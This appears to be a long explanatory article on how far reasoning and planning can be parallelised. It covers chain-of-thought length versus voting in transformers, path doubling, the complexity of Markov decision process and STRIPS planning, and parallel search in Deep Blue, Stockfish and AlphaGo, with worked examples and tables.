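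These tests favour parallel sampling in one way, because checking a path is trivial and the verifier never makes mistakes. They are harsh in another, because the shortest-path model had to imitate chains that depend on looking ahead, which its four layers couldn't do. A network with more layers might look further ahead. A two-layer version of the model had less depth per token and needed more tokens. It failed on the larger graphs when its chains listed each vertex once, but solved them when they also wrote out every step of backtracking.

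A model can also learn to use longer chains without being trained on examples of them. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a path model for Bridge(3), sampled answers to 500,000 problems, kept the chains that passed the check and trained the model further on those. Four iterations raised its evidence accuracy from 21.16% to 92.02%. Its successful chains became longer than any in the original training data and included backtracking, which those data did not contain. Accuracy also rose at every fixed length limit, so longer chains do not account for all of the improvement.

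### Large models, and when more chains are the better purchase

The same pattern appeared in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Mirtaheri and colleagues used a small graph with two stages and no dead ends, and numbered its vertices in 32 random ways. They had each model write chains of 4,096 tokens, inserting "wait" whenever a chain was about to end early. They then cut the chains off at regular intervals, asked for an answer at each cut, and calculated how votes among up to 64 chains would turn out.

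The models needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than chance. Below that length, adding more chains to the vote hardly helped. Part of this threshold comes from the models' habit of spending many of their early tokens describing a general approach before they started on the graph. A model could also write a better 500-token chain by planning for that length than by being cut off there. The experiment therefore shows that these models needed some minimum length, but it probably overstates what that minimum has to be.

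Above the threshold, parallel sampling becomes useful, because voting can only amplify a small advantage that each chain already has. If each chain is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among 65 chains is right about 95% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, the vote is also right 50% of the time. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once chains are long enough, lengthening them further brings diminishing returns, and adding more chains is a better use of compute.

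That conclusion fits poorly with their small-model results. On Bridge(5), longer chains beat more chains at every total token count they tried, even past the threshold. Their use of token counts to measure computation may explain part of this. A transformer uses all the previous tokens in a chain to produce each new one, so computation grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, and token counts understate the computation that long chains need. They also expect the best mix to differ between problems.

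Extra length helps only if the later steps use the earlier ones. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) looks at methods that repeatedly ask an off-the-shelf model to revise its answer. It finds no demonstration that these methods produce better answers than independent sampling, and it finds several studies in which revising did not help at all. A common failure is that the model keeps returning to the same answers. A long transcript of this kind may contain little more useful reasoning than its first attempt.

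### Doubling the known path

Connectivity is in NC, so these results don't make it inherently serial. The usual parallel method, called path doubling or pointer jumping, needs very few rounds.

Take a path of 1,024 edges and put one worker at each vertex. At first each worker knows only the next vertex along. In each round, every worker looks up the farthest vertex it knows about, asks the worker there how far *it* can see, and adds that stretch to its own. After one round, the worker at the start knows where two edges lead. It then asks the worker two edges away, who by now also knows two edges' worth, and so learns where four edges lead. Its known distance grows like this:

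1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 128 → 256 → 512 → 1,024

The workers need only ten rounds, while a single walker would take 1,024 steps, one after another. The workers make about 10,000 lookups in total, roughly ten times as many as the walker, but at about a hundredth of the depth.

The same method works for logical deduction. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of four rules, A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E. One parallel pass combines neighbouring rules into A→C, B→D and C→E. A second pass combines A→C with C→E to give A→E, so two passes replace four sequential deductions.

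When a graph branches, there is no single neighbour for a worker to follow, so the general method keeps a table recording, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most 2^ℓ edges joins them. Each round doubles that length by trying every vertex *k* as a midpoint and recording a path from *i* to *j* if one leads from *i* to *k* and another from *k* to *j*. This takes about *n*³ checks per round, or around a billion for 1,025 vertices. The method greatly reduces depth, but over the ten rounds needed it does millions of times more work than a single computer, which could search a sparse graph of that size in a few thousand steps.

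*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* builds this method into a transformer that repeats a block of two layers, once per doubling. Including the layers before and after the repeated block, 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. The input also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 vertices. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore solve connectivity on modest graphs without writing any chain of thought, at least in principle. This is consistent with the first theorem of Mirtaheri and colleagues, which concerns what happens as graphs grow without limit.

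For undirected graphs, there are parallel methods that need much less computation. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer layer can do roughly what many machines with small memories can do in one round of exchanging messages. A transformer can therefore find the connected pieces of a graph using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected vertices.

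A widely used conjecture implies that connectivity still needs some depth. Under the conjecture, if each machine can hold only a small part of the graph, the number of rounds needed to tell one ring of *N* vertices from two separate rings of *N*/2 grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *N*. If this is true, parallel workers can cut a million steps to about twenty rounds, but not to two or three.

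The evidence is mixed on whether trained models discover doubling. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers to follow a chain of *k* lookups through a sequence and found that the depth they needed grew with the logarithm of *k*, as doubling would predict. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a model that loops its layers learned to decide whether one vertex can reach another, but it needed about one loop for each edge on the path. With one loop fewer, its accuracy fell to chance. The looped design would have allowed doubling, but the model apparently learned to follow the path one edge at a time.

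### Voting compared with exchanging results

Path doubling works because each worker builds on what others have found. In the example with two paths of 100 vertices, suppose one chain walks 50 vertices inward from *s* and another walks 50 inward from *t*₁. Neither can answer the question alone, but comparing the vertices they visited settles it. The right target is *t*₁ if the two lists share a vertex, and *t*₂ otherwise. A majority vote can't make this comparison because it uses only each chain's final answer. The exponential gap that Mirtaheri and colleagues found therefore applies to independent attempts, not to parallel computation in general.

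*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that vote with agents that communicate, allowing both the same depth. The task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of *N* bits contains an odd number of ones. Agents that communicate can each take part of the string, then combine their answers in pairs. With *N* agents, the depth grows with the logarithm of *N*. If agents each read the whole string, reason to that same depth and vote, the number of agents has to grow almost exponentially with *N*.

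Unlike the first theorem of Mirtaheri and colleagues, this one needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes. However, it applies only to votes that must be right on every input, and it assumes an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at a single position. Tests with Llama-3.3-70B were still consistent with it. On strings of 16 to 512 bits, agents that combined their results in a tree consistently beat a majority vote among eight agents, and the advantage grew with string length. Using 16 voters instead of eight brought no significant improvement.

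When agents exchange results, one agent's mistake carries into the next agent's work. Suppose each agent computes the parity of four bits or four earlier results, and gets it wrong 1% of the time. A string of 256 bits needs 85 such calls. The final answer is then wrong about 41% of the time, according to the formula that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues derive. Agents that exchange results therefore have to be very accurate at each step.

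Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a team of agents gains no significant depth advantage over a single agent if the amount of communication stays fixed as the input grows. On some tasks, a team gains no such advantage even with plenty of messages. In one such task, agents hold facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary" and receive a question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?". In the worst case, the facts needed for successive steps alternate between two agents, which can send each other only one token at a time. The depth then grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in the question.

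This is consistent with path doubling, which also follows a chain of links, because the workers in path doubling can send each other much more. A thousand workers exchange partial routes in every round. Two agents with a narrow channel between them can't do that, so adding agents that hold other facts doesn't help.

### Parallel structure inside a model

A single model can also exchange information among parallel workers if its design lets it update many partial results at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares ordinary chains of thought with transformers that loop their layers. Each loop updates every position in the input, so all the steps of a calculation that are ready can run together. In the paper's constructions, a calculation therefore needs loops in proportion to its depth, whereas a chain of thought needs tokens in proportion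 to the total work.

Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model to decide whether one vertex can reach another in directed graphs of size 32. Their accuracies were:

| Loops | Looped transformer | Chain-of-thought steps | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.8% | 8 | 81.0% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 16 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 99.0% | 32 | 88.2% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 64 | 100.0% |

Six loops did about as well as a chain of 64 steps. The number of loops needed for high accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the graph's size. This would be expected if the model combined partial paths, but accuracy alone isn't enough to establish which method it learned.

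A loop takes more computation than a token because the model reprocesses the entire input each time. Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar time, because modern hardware often waits for data from memory when generating tokens one by one and could do more arithmetic while it waits. Their construction also requires the model's size to grow with the size of the calculation, so the saving in depth again comes from extra width. Loops didn't do better on every task. On edit distance, which measures how much editing it takes to turn one string into another, eight loops reached 90.7%, compared with 94.8% for a chain of 64 steps.

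Chain of thought also has the advantage of choosing tokens at random. A model can use those random choices to run a series of trials and estimate a quantity that is too hard to compute exactly, such as the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula. The looped models in Xu and Sato's comparison make no random choices until they write their output. Xu and Sato prove that chains of thought can approximate some counts that these looped models can't, assuming that randomness helps with counting problems of this kind.

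## Planning with certain and uncertain outcomes

The doubling method cuts a thousand steps of path-finding to ten rounds, but it relies on every edge leading where the map shows. Planners often lack that certainty, and even a small element of chance in each move makes the method fail.

Take a robot that has to cross this small floor to reach its charger:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | D | charger |
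| wall | stairwell | wall |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In the certain version every move works, so the robot reaches its goal by moving right twice. In the uncertain version the floor slopes towards the bottom of the map, and on one move in five the robot slides one square down instead of moving in the chosen direction. If it slides from D, it falls into the stairwell and the trip ends. If it slides from S, it hits the wall and stays where it is. The short route therefore risks a fall into the stairwell, while the longer route through A, B and C mostly avoids that risk.

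### Value iteration by hand

Both versions are Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states (here, the squares), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and it may also depend on how many moves are left.

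Value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, finds the best policy by working backwards from the end. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, write its central step like this:

*v*ₙ(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *v*ₙ₋₁(*s*′) ]

Here *v*ₙ(*s*) is the best expected total reward from state *s* with *n* moves left. *R* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability of landing in state *s*′, and *γ* is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. For the robot, we can set *γ* to 1 and give a single reward of 1 for reaching the charger. Then *v*ₙ(*s*) is the highest probability of reaching the charger within *n* moves, which is 1 at the charger and 0 at the stairwell.

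With one move left, the robot can reach the charger only from C, where moving down always works, and from D, where moving right works 80% of the time. With two moves left, going right from S gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With three, a slip at S leaves time for another try, so going right gives 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768. The full results are:

| Moves left | A | B | C | D | S | Best first move from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
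| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | right |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.768 | right |
| 4 | 0.922 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.870 | up |

With four moves left, going right from S gives 0.794 but going up gives 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.768 = 0.870, so the best first move changes. This comparison requires the value of A with three moves left, which depends on the value of B with two, which depends on C and D with one. Processors can update all the squares in a round at once, but the rounds have to happen in order.

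The discount factor *γ*, which sets how much weight a planner gives to future costs, largely determines how many rounds it needs. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) shows that after *n* rounds the estimates are off by at most 2*Mγ*ⁿ/(1 − *γ*), where *M* is the largest cost of a single action. If *M* is 1 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, this bound implies that 51 rounds are enough at *γ* = 0.9, 757 at 0.99 and about 9,900 at 0.999. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so adding states requires more processors but not more rounds.

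Littman and colleagues also show value iteration being slow on a trivial problem. At *γ* = 0.99, an agent can pay a fee of 98.01 now or pay 1 on every later move forever, at a discounted cost of 99. The fee is slightly better, but value iteration selects the endless charge for roughly the first 458 rounds, because its horizon is still too short to count enough of that charge. Doubling would find the answer much sooner, since the cost of 2*m* moves is the cost of *m* moves times 1 + *γ*^*m*, and nine doublings cover 512 moves. The problem is deterministic, and the long chain of steps comes from using value iteration to solve it.

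### Why chance makes the difference

When outcomes are certain, planning is path-finding with a reward on each edge. Path doubling still works if its table records the best total reward between two states instead of whether a path joins them.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning can be done very fast in parallel when each action's outcome is certain. This holds whether the planner optimizes over a fixed number of moves, a discounted endless future, or the long-run average. They also proved that when outcomes involve chance, all three versions are P-complete, like the circuit value problem.

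Doubling also works on probabilities if the robot follows a fixed policy. The chance of getting from S to B in four moves is a sum over midpoints, in which each term multiplies the chance of reaching the midpoint in two moves by the chance of getting from there to B in two more. The difficulty arises when chance is combined with choice, as we can see by trying to split the robot's four-move plan in half.

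Suppose one team plans the first two moves from S while another works out what each square is worth with two moves left. The first team is seriously considering two plans. In the cautious plan, the robot heads up and then right, but turns right if it slips at S. It ends up at B with probability 64%, at S with 20% and at D with 16%. In the other plan, the robot keeps heading right and ends up at the charger with probability 64%, in the stairwell with 16%, at D with 16% and at S with 4%. Given the values of the other squares, the cautious plan is better only if B is worth more than 0.84. B is actually worth 0.96, but the first team doesn't know that yet.

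When outcomes are certain, the first team could report one number for each midpoint and let the second team choose. If chance is involved, each policy produces a different spread of midpoints, and any of these spreads might be best. The robot has to choose among four moves on five of this floor's squares, so there are 1,024 possible rules for a single move and about 10¹⁵ for five moves in a row. Most are clearly bad and easy to discard, but nobody knows a general way to keep the list short.

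A small construction shows why this kind of planning is P-complete. Each gate in a circuit of AND and OR gates becomes a room with two exits, which lead to the gate's two inputs. The robot chooses its exit in an OR room, and a coin toss determines the exit in an AND room. An input of 1 is a safe ending, and an input of 0 carries a penalty. The robot can be certain of avoiding the penalty exactly when the circuit outputs 1, so solving the planning problem also evaluates the circuit. The construction also covers circuits with NOT gates, since these can be pushed down to the inputs.

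This result still assumes that P differs from NC, but Balaji and colleagues found a case that doesn't need that assumption. They studied planning with uncertain outcomes when the number of moves can be exponential in the length of the problem's description. The number one billion, for example, takes only thirty binary digits to write. Choosing the best first move is then EXPTIME-complete, and so provably outside P. Thirty doublings would cover a billion moves if outcomes were certain, but when they are uncertain, no method can solve every problem of this kind in polynomial time, even on polynomially many processors. The unrolled calculation has exponentially many sequential steps but only polynomially much work in each, so extra processors have little to do at any one time.

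### When a rough answer is no easier

The rooms-and-coins construction depends on very small probabilities. If the robot has to win thirty coin tosses in a row to reach the one bad ending, its chance of a penalty is about one in a billion. Few people would care whether that chance is zero, and an approximate planner could ignore it. Liu and colleagues therefore proved their theorem on sequential decisions for approximate planners too.

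Their agent sees two circuits. One is an arbitrary circuit of alternating AND and OR gates, with its inputs. The other is a simple chain of gates that all output 1. The agent first picks a gate from one circuit, which removes the other circuit, and can then pick one more gate at each step. If every gate it has picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise, it gets nothing. The best first pick therefore depends on which circuit has the deeper gate that outputs 1.

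An older theorem says that estimating this depth is P-complete even if the estimate may be off by any fixed factor. A good agent's choices would provide such an estimate, because we could offer it the same circuit against chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all in parallel, and see where its choice switches. So if P contains inherently serial problems, no fast parallel decision rule can guarantee 1% of the best reward, or any other fixed fraction, on every pair of circuits.

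This environment is consistent with the 1987 result, even though nothing in it happens by chance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assumed that the planner is given a table listing every state. Here a state is a set of selected gates, and a circuit with 100 gates has up to 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, so path doubling would need an impossibly large table.

Liu and colleagues list several ways around their theorem. A slow, serial learning process might find a good policy that then runs fast, or an agent may simulate the environment step by step before it acts. Some applications can also tolerate terrible results on rare inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain an experiment on simulated humanoid movement, in which networks with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed networks with 4 layers of width 4,096. But extra layers also change how a network learns, and nobody has shown that controlling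 a humanoid resembles comparing circuits.

### Plans too long to write down

Planning programs usually work from compact descriptions. In the STRIPS format, a state is a list of conditions that are true or false, and each action has preconditions that must hold and postconditions that it brings about. Thirty conditions are enough to describe a billion states. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is still PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, still list the case of one precondition and one postcondition as unsettled. That case is NP-hard,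 but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete.

Even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Suppose our robot faces thirty switches, all off, and must turn them all on. It can turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is already on, and doing so turns all of those off. The switch settings then follow the binary numbers in order, so the robot needs 1,073,741,823 actions, which would take 34 years at one per second.

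Finding this plan is easy, though. To learn which switch the robot presses at action *k*, we write *k* in binary, count the zeros at the end and add one. Action 12 is 1100 in binary, so the robot presses the third switch from the right. A billion processors could write down the whole plan almost at once, each working out a single action. Carrying it out would still take 34 years, because each press depends on the state of the switches after the previous press.

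A short plan can also take a lot of serial reasoning to find. In the circuit game above, the difficult part is a single choice between two options, but finding the better one may take a very long chain of reasoning. The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to the serial depth needed to find it.

For plans in general, Bylander describes a recursive test with little depth. It checks whether some plan of at most *N* actions leads from one state to another by trying every possible halfway state and running the same test on both halves. Each level of the recursion halves *N*, so a plan of a billion actions needs only thirty levels. A serial computer can run the test with little memory, though it may take an extremely long time.

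A parallel machine would do all the checks in a round at the same time. With thirty conditions there are 2³⁰ states, so a table of all pairs has 2⁶⁰ entries, and trying every midpoint for each entry takes 2⁹⁰ checks, or about 10²⁷, per round. These problems are hard for parallel machines mainly because of their size, since a machine with 10²⁷ processors could easily run the thirty rounds of doubling.

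Some compact problems are much easier than this worst case. In the blocks world, a standard test for planning programs, one can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, though finding the shortest plan is still NP-hard. Planning gets harder if the robot can't see exactly which square it is on. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that even planning from a full table of states then becomes PSPACE-complete. The *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) places different versions of planning in classes ranging from highly parallel ones up to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the problem is written down.

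### Sampling a few possible futures

A planner that needs only one good move from its current state doesn't have to estimate the value of every state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) assumes that the planner has a simulator, which takes any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, the planner tries each of *k* actions *C* times. It repeats this from every state the simulator returns, to a depth of *H* moves. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state.

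The running time is proportional to

(*kC*)^*H*

which does not depend on the number of states. For a robot with four possible moves, ten samples of each and a look-ahead of five moves, the bottom of the tree has 40⁵, or about 102 million, simulated states. The figure would be the same for a floor with six squares or six trillion. Looking one move further ahead makes it 4.1 billion.

Ten samples give a poor picture of where a move might lead if it has a million possible outcomes. The planner needs only the average value of those outcomes, however, and a modest sample can estimate that quite well. Kearns and colleagues prove that a policy built this way comes within *ε* of the best possible value if

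*H* = log_*γ*(*λ*/*V*), rounded up

*C* = (*V*²/*λ*²) × [2*H* log(*kHV*²/*λ*²) + log(*R*/*λ*)]

where *R* is the largest reward, *V* = *R*/(1 − *γ*) and *λ* = *ε*(1 − *γ*)²/4. These guarantees are extremely expensive. For a robot with four moves, *R* = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and a discount factor of only 0.5, *H* is 9 and *C* is about 28 million, so the tree has more than 10⁷² branches. Sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, cuts the running time to its square root, but 10³⁶ is still far out of reach. In practice people use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee.

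Sparse sampling reduces width for problems with very many states, but it doesn't shorten the chain of dependent steps. The simulator has to produce the second state before the third, and the algorithm then has to compute values back up through the same *H* levels. Liu and colleagues similarly note that, in learning from simulated runs, averaging more runs reduces noise, but each run still has to proceed step by step. Sampling works well on parallel machines when a short look-ahead is enough, because the number of levels then stays small however many states there are.

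The exponential growth with *H* is unavoidable for a planner whose only information comes from its simulator. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a branching maze that has two choices at each of *H* junctions and a reward at one random ending. Any planner that reliably finds the reward has to call the simulator on the order of 2^*H* times, or about a billion for thirty junctions. A billion simulators running in parallel could each follow a different route and finish in thirty steps.

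When different branches reach the same state, the planner can merge them. The robot can end up in only seven places, counting the charger and the stairwell, so the merged tree is never more than seven states wide, and searching it amounts to value iteration. Later planners save work by choosing which states to expand. The method in *Optimistic planning for sparsely stochastic systems* (Buşoniu, Munos and colleagues, 2011) expands one state at a time, picking each to improve its estimates of how good the actions are. This spends less computation on unpromising branches but adds serial depth, because each choice depends on the results of earlier ones. Programs that search game trees make the same trade-off.

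### Plans that wait on the world

A simulator can return to the starting square and try a different move. Kearns and colleagues contrast this with "irreversible" experience, in which an agent lives through one continuous series of events and can't go back. A robot on a real floor has this kind of experience. Its policy can be ready before it sets off, but it can't look up its second move until it sees whether it slipped on the first.

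Waiting for each outcome hardly matters for a robot that moves once a second, but the wait is much longer for a doctor who adjusts a patient's dose every two weeks based on the patient's response. Four rounds of treatment and response take eight weeks. If there are three possible responses each time, a computer can prepare for all 81 possible histories in advance, which removes any delay for computation, but the doctor still has to wait to learn which history this patient will have.

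Sometimes people can instead run several real tests at once. Suppose a pipe has 1,024 sections and one of them leaks. A test at any joint shows which side the leak is on. An engineer with one gauge can find the leak in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle joint of the part that contains it. An engineer with 1,023 gauges can test every joint in a single round. The extra gauges save nine rounds of waiting, which extra computers could not do. The doctor can't use this approach, because treating a thousand other patients shows how people usually respond, and this patient may be different.

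### Features that make planning resist parallel work

A manager who sets the outflow from a reservoir every week for twenty years, without knowing how much rain will fall, faces a choice and a chance event at every step. If there are 100 possible water levels, the horizon is long compared with the number of states. Value iteration takes 1,040 rounds, one for each week, and each round is so small that a few thousand processors could do all of it at once. Adding a million more would not make it faster.

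How long the effects of a decision last also matters. If floods fill the reservoir every spring whatever the manager did the year before, each year begins in the same state. Twenty teams can then plan one year each, and the longest chain falls from 1,040 rounds to 52. If the reservoir takes decades to refill, a decision in the first week can affect the last, so the work can't be divided this way. Littman and colleagues recommend looking for weakly linked parts of a problem, such as the years in the first case. They cite Dimitri Bertsekas's observation that one version of value iteration converges faster when the effects of the starting state fade quickly.

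The number of rounds also depends on how precise the answer has to be. If one outflow is clearly better than the others, a planner may see this by looking a few months ahead, and sampling is enough. If two outflows differ only in their chance of causing a drought fifteen years later, the planner has to follow the consequences that far and estimate small probabilities accurately.

Ten connected reservoirs would have 10²⁰ combinations of water levels, too many to list in a table. The manager would have to rely on sampling or on some special structure in the river system. Sampling would be feasible only for short look-aheads, so a decision whose effects last for decades would need another method.

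## Chess and Go: searching a game tree on many processors

In chess and Go, a careful player assumes that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the player, rather than averaging over possible outcomes as a planner facing chance can. Programmers have run chess and Go programs on parallel machines for decades, and some have directly measured whether extra processors help as much as extra time.

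### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program can play A, B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for itself:

| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The opponent will pick the lowest score in whichever row the program chooses, so A guarantees 5, B 3 and C 2. The program plays A because it has the highest guaranteed score. This rule is called minimax. In a deeper search, the program works back from the final positions, taking the minimum on the opponent's moves and the maximum on its own.

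Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move while scoring fewer positions. The program scores the first row in full and finds that A is worth 5. The first reply to B scores 3, so B is worth at most 3 and the program can skip the other two replies. It can also skip the last two replies to C after scoring the first. It therefore scores five positions instead of nine. If it had started with C and then tried B and A, it would have needed to score all nine, so the saving depends on trying good moves first.

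In a realistic search the saving is enormous. With 30 moves per position and a look-ahead of six moves, three by each side, there are 30⁶ or 729 million final positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs only

30³ + 30³ − 1 = 53,999

To show that its best move is worth at least a certain score, the program has to consider one good move of its own at each turn and all 30 of the opponent's replies, which makes 30³ positions over six moves. To show that no other move is worth more, it has to consider all 30 of its own moves at each turn but only one good reply to each. That makes another 30³ positions, one of which is also in the first set.

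Plain minimax is easy to do in parallel. In a tree six levels deep with 30 moves at each position, a machine with 729 million processors could score every final position at once. Picking the best of 30 scores by comparing them in pairs takes five rounds, so working back through all six levels takes 30 rounds. But this does 13,500 times as much work as a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search. A machine with 480 processors that ignored pruning would have to score about 1.5 million positions on each processor, and would take about 28 times as long as a single processor with perfect ordering. Real programs order their moves imperfectly, which narrows the gap but leaves it very large.

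Game search to a fixed look-ahead is therefore serial mainly because programs try to save work. In the small example, three workers who take one row each will score all nine positions in three time units, because the 5 is found too late for any of them to skip a position. If they instead score the three replies to A together, and then the first replies to B and C, they need only two time units and five scores. Parallel chess programs have often followed this pattern, but a large tree has many points where processors may have to wait for a first result.

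### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how a master processor searched the top of the tree and handed positions to 29 worker processors, which searched a few levels further and passed the last levels to the chips. Where the first move's score could affect the search of the others, Deep Blue had to evaluate that move before searching the rest in parallel.

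In tests on quiet positions, the search ran about 18 times faster with 24 chips than with one, an efficiency of 75%. In positions with many long forcing sequences, it ran only about 7 times faster, an efficiency of 30%. Deep Blue followed forcing lines much further than other lines, so some branches grew far bigger than their neighbours, which made the work hard to divide evenly.

Campbell and colleagues estimated, from only indirect evidence, that the full machine was about 12% efficient in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones. Its 480 chips were therefore equivalent to roughly 58 perfectly efficient chips in quiet positions and 38 in tactical ones. Much of this loss came from the machine's design. The master was a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes, and the workers couldn't communicate with each other directly. The team hardly changed the parallel search between the 1996 and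 1997 matches because it preferred to improve how Deep Blue evaluated positions.

### More threads or more time?

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, runs on ordinary processors and searches with several threads, which are streams of instructions that a processor can run at the same time. The threads all search from the same position and share a table of results in memory, so when one thread reaches a position that another has already searched, it can often reuse the result. Small differences in timing are enough to send the threads down different branches, so Stockfish doesn't assign them separate parts of the tree. Programmers call this method lazy SMP.

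Developers compare engines by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above another can expect to score about 64%, counting draws as half a point, and a player rated 200 points above can expect about 76%. *Useful data*, a page from Stockfish's documentation, includes older matches that compare extra threads with extra time. Each time limit covers a whole game, with a small addition for each move.

| First player | Second player | First player's Elo advantage |
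|---|---|---|
| 8 threads, 60 seconds | 1 thread, 60 seconds | +179 |
| 1 thread, 480 seconds | 1 thread, 60 seconds | +218 |
| 8 threads, 10 seconds | 1 thread, 10 seconds | +327 |
| 8 threads, 10 seconds | 1 thread, 80 seconds | −66 |

In the longer games, using eight threads gained 82% as many points as allowing eight times as much time. If every doubling of time adds the same number of points, eight threads were worth about 5.5 times as much time. The ten-second games give nearly the same figure.

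The loss is smaller with fewer threads. In *Stockfish 8*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, one thread with double the time beat two threads by 6 ± 5 points over 3,000 games. Kai Laskos calculated from this that the second thread made the engine 1.91 times as fast. Grant (2024), in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, reported that for another engine, Torch, doubling the number of cores was almost as good as doubling the time.

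In games with a budget of about 240 million positions, Stockfish with 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as with a single thread to play equally well. Shorter searches wasted more. Longer searches produce bigger trees, which have useful work for more threads, much as Gustafson's physicists used bigger machines for bigger problems. *Useful data* extends this trend to predict an efficiency of 80% or more for over 300 threads at championship time limits, which are far longer than those tested.

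Extra threads don't improve the search in quite the same way as extra time. In *Time to depth concerns*, Bicknell found that Stockfish reached a given look-ahead only three to four times sooner with 24 threads than with one. But look-ahead turned out to be a poor measure of strength. In a later TalkChess discussion, *Lazy SMP* (Bicknell and others, 2022), Ronald Friederich tested the engine rofChade with a fixed look-ahead, counted in single moves by either side. With 32 threads and a look-ahead of 13, it beat a single thread with a look-ahead of 15 by 51 points, and one with a look-ahead of 16 by 10 points. Modern engines skip many moves based on quick guesses, and extra threads can examine some of the moves that a single thread would miss.

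Extra hardware now adds fewer rating points because the best engines rarely lose. By March 2026, Stockfish 18 on four cores was rated only 10 points above the same engine on two, and about nine in ten of its games were draws.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search never worked well in Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers struggled to find a good way to score unfinished games. The strongest Go programs turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a lopsided tree by running many simulations and spending most of them on the moves that look best. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind's program AlphaGo did this. Each simulation has four stages:

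1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each level until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it may add a new position there, and a neural network called the policy network estimates how likely a good player would be to choose each move from it.
3. Evaluation: a second network, the value network, estimates who is winning. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a fast, partly random game played from that position to the end.
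4. Backup: the program updates the visit count and average result of every move along the path.

In the selection stage, AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times simulations have tried it, and *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number of visits to all the moves from that position. The constant *c* determines how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

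Here is a small case with *c* = 1, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Move | *P* | Visits | Wins | *Q* | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

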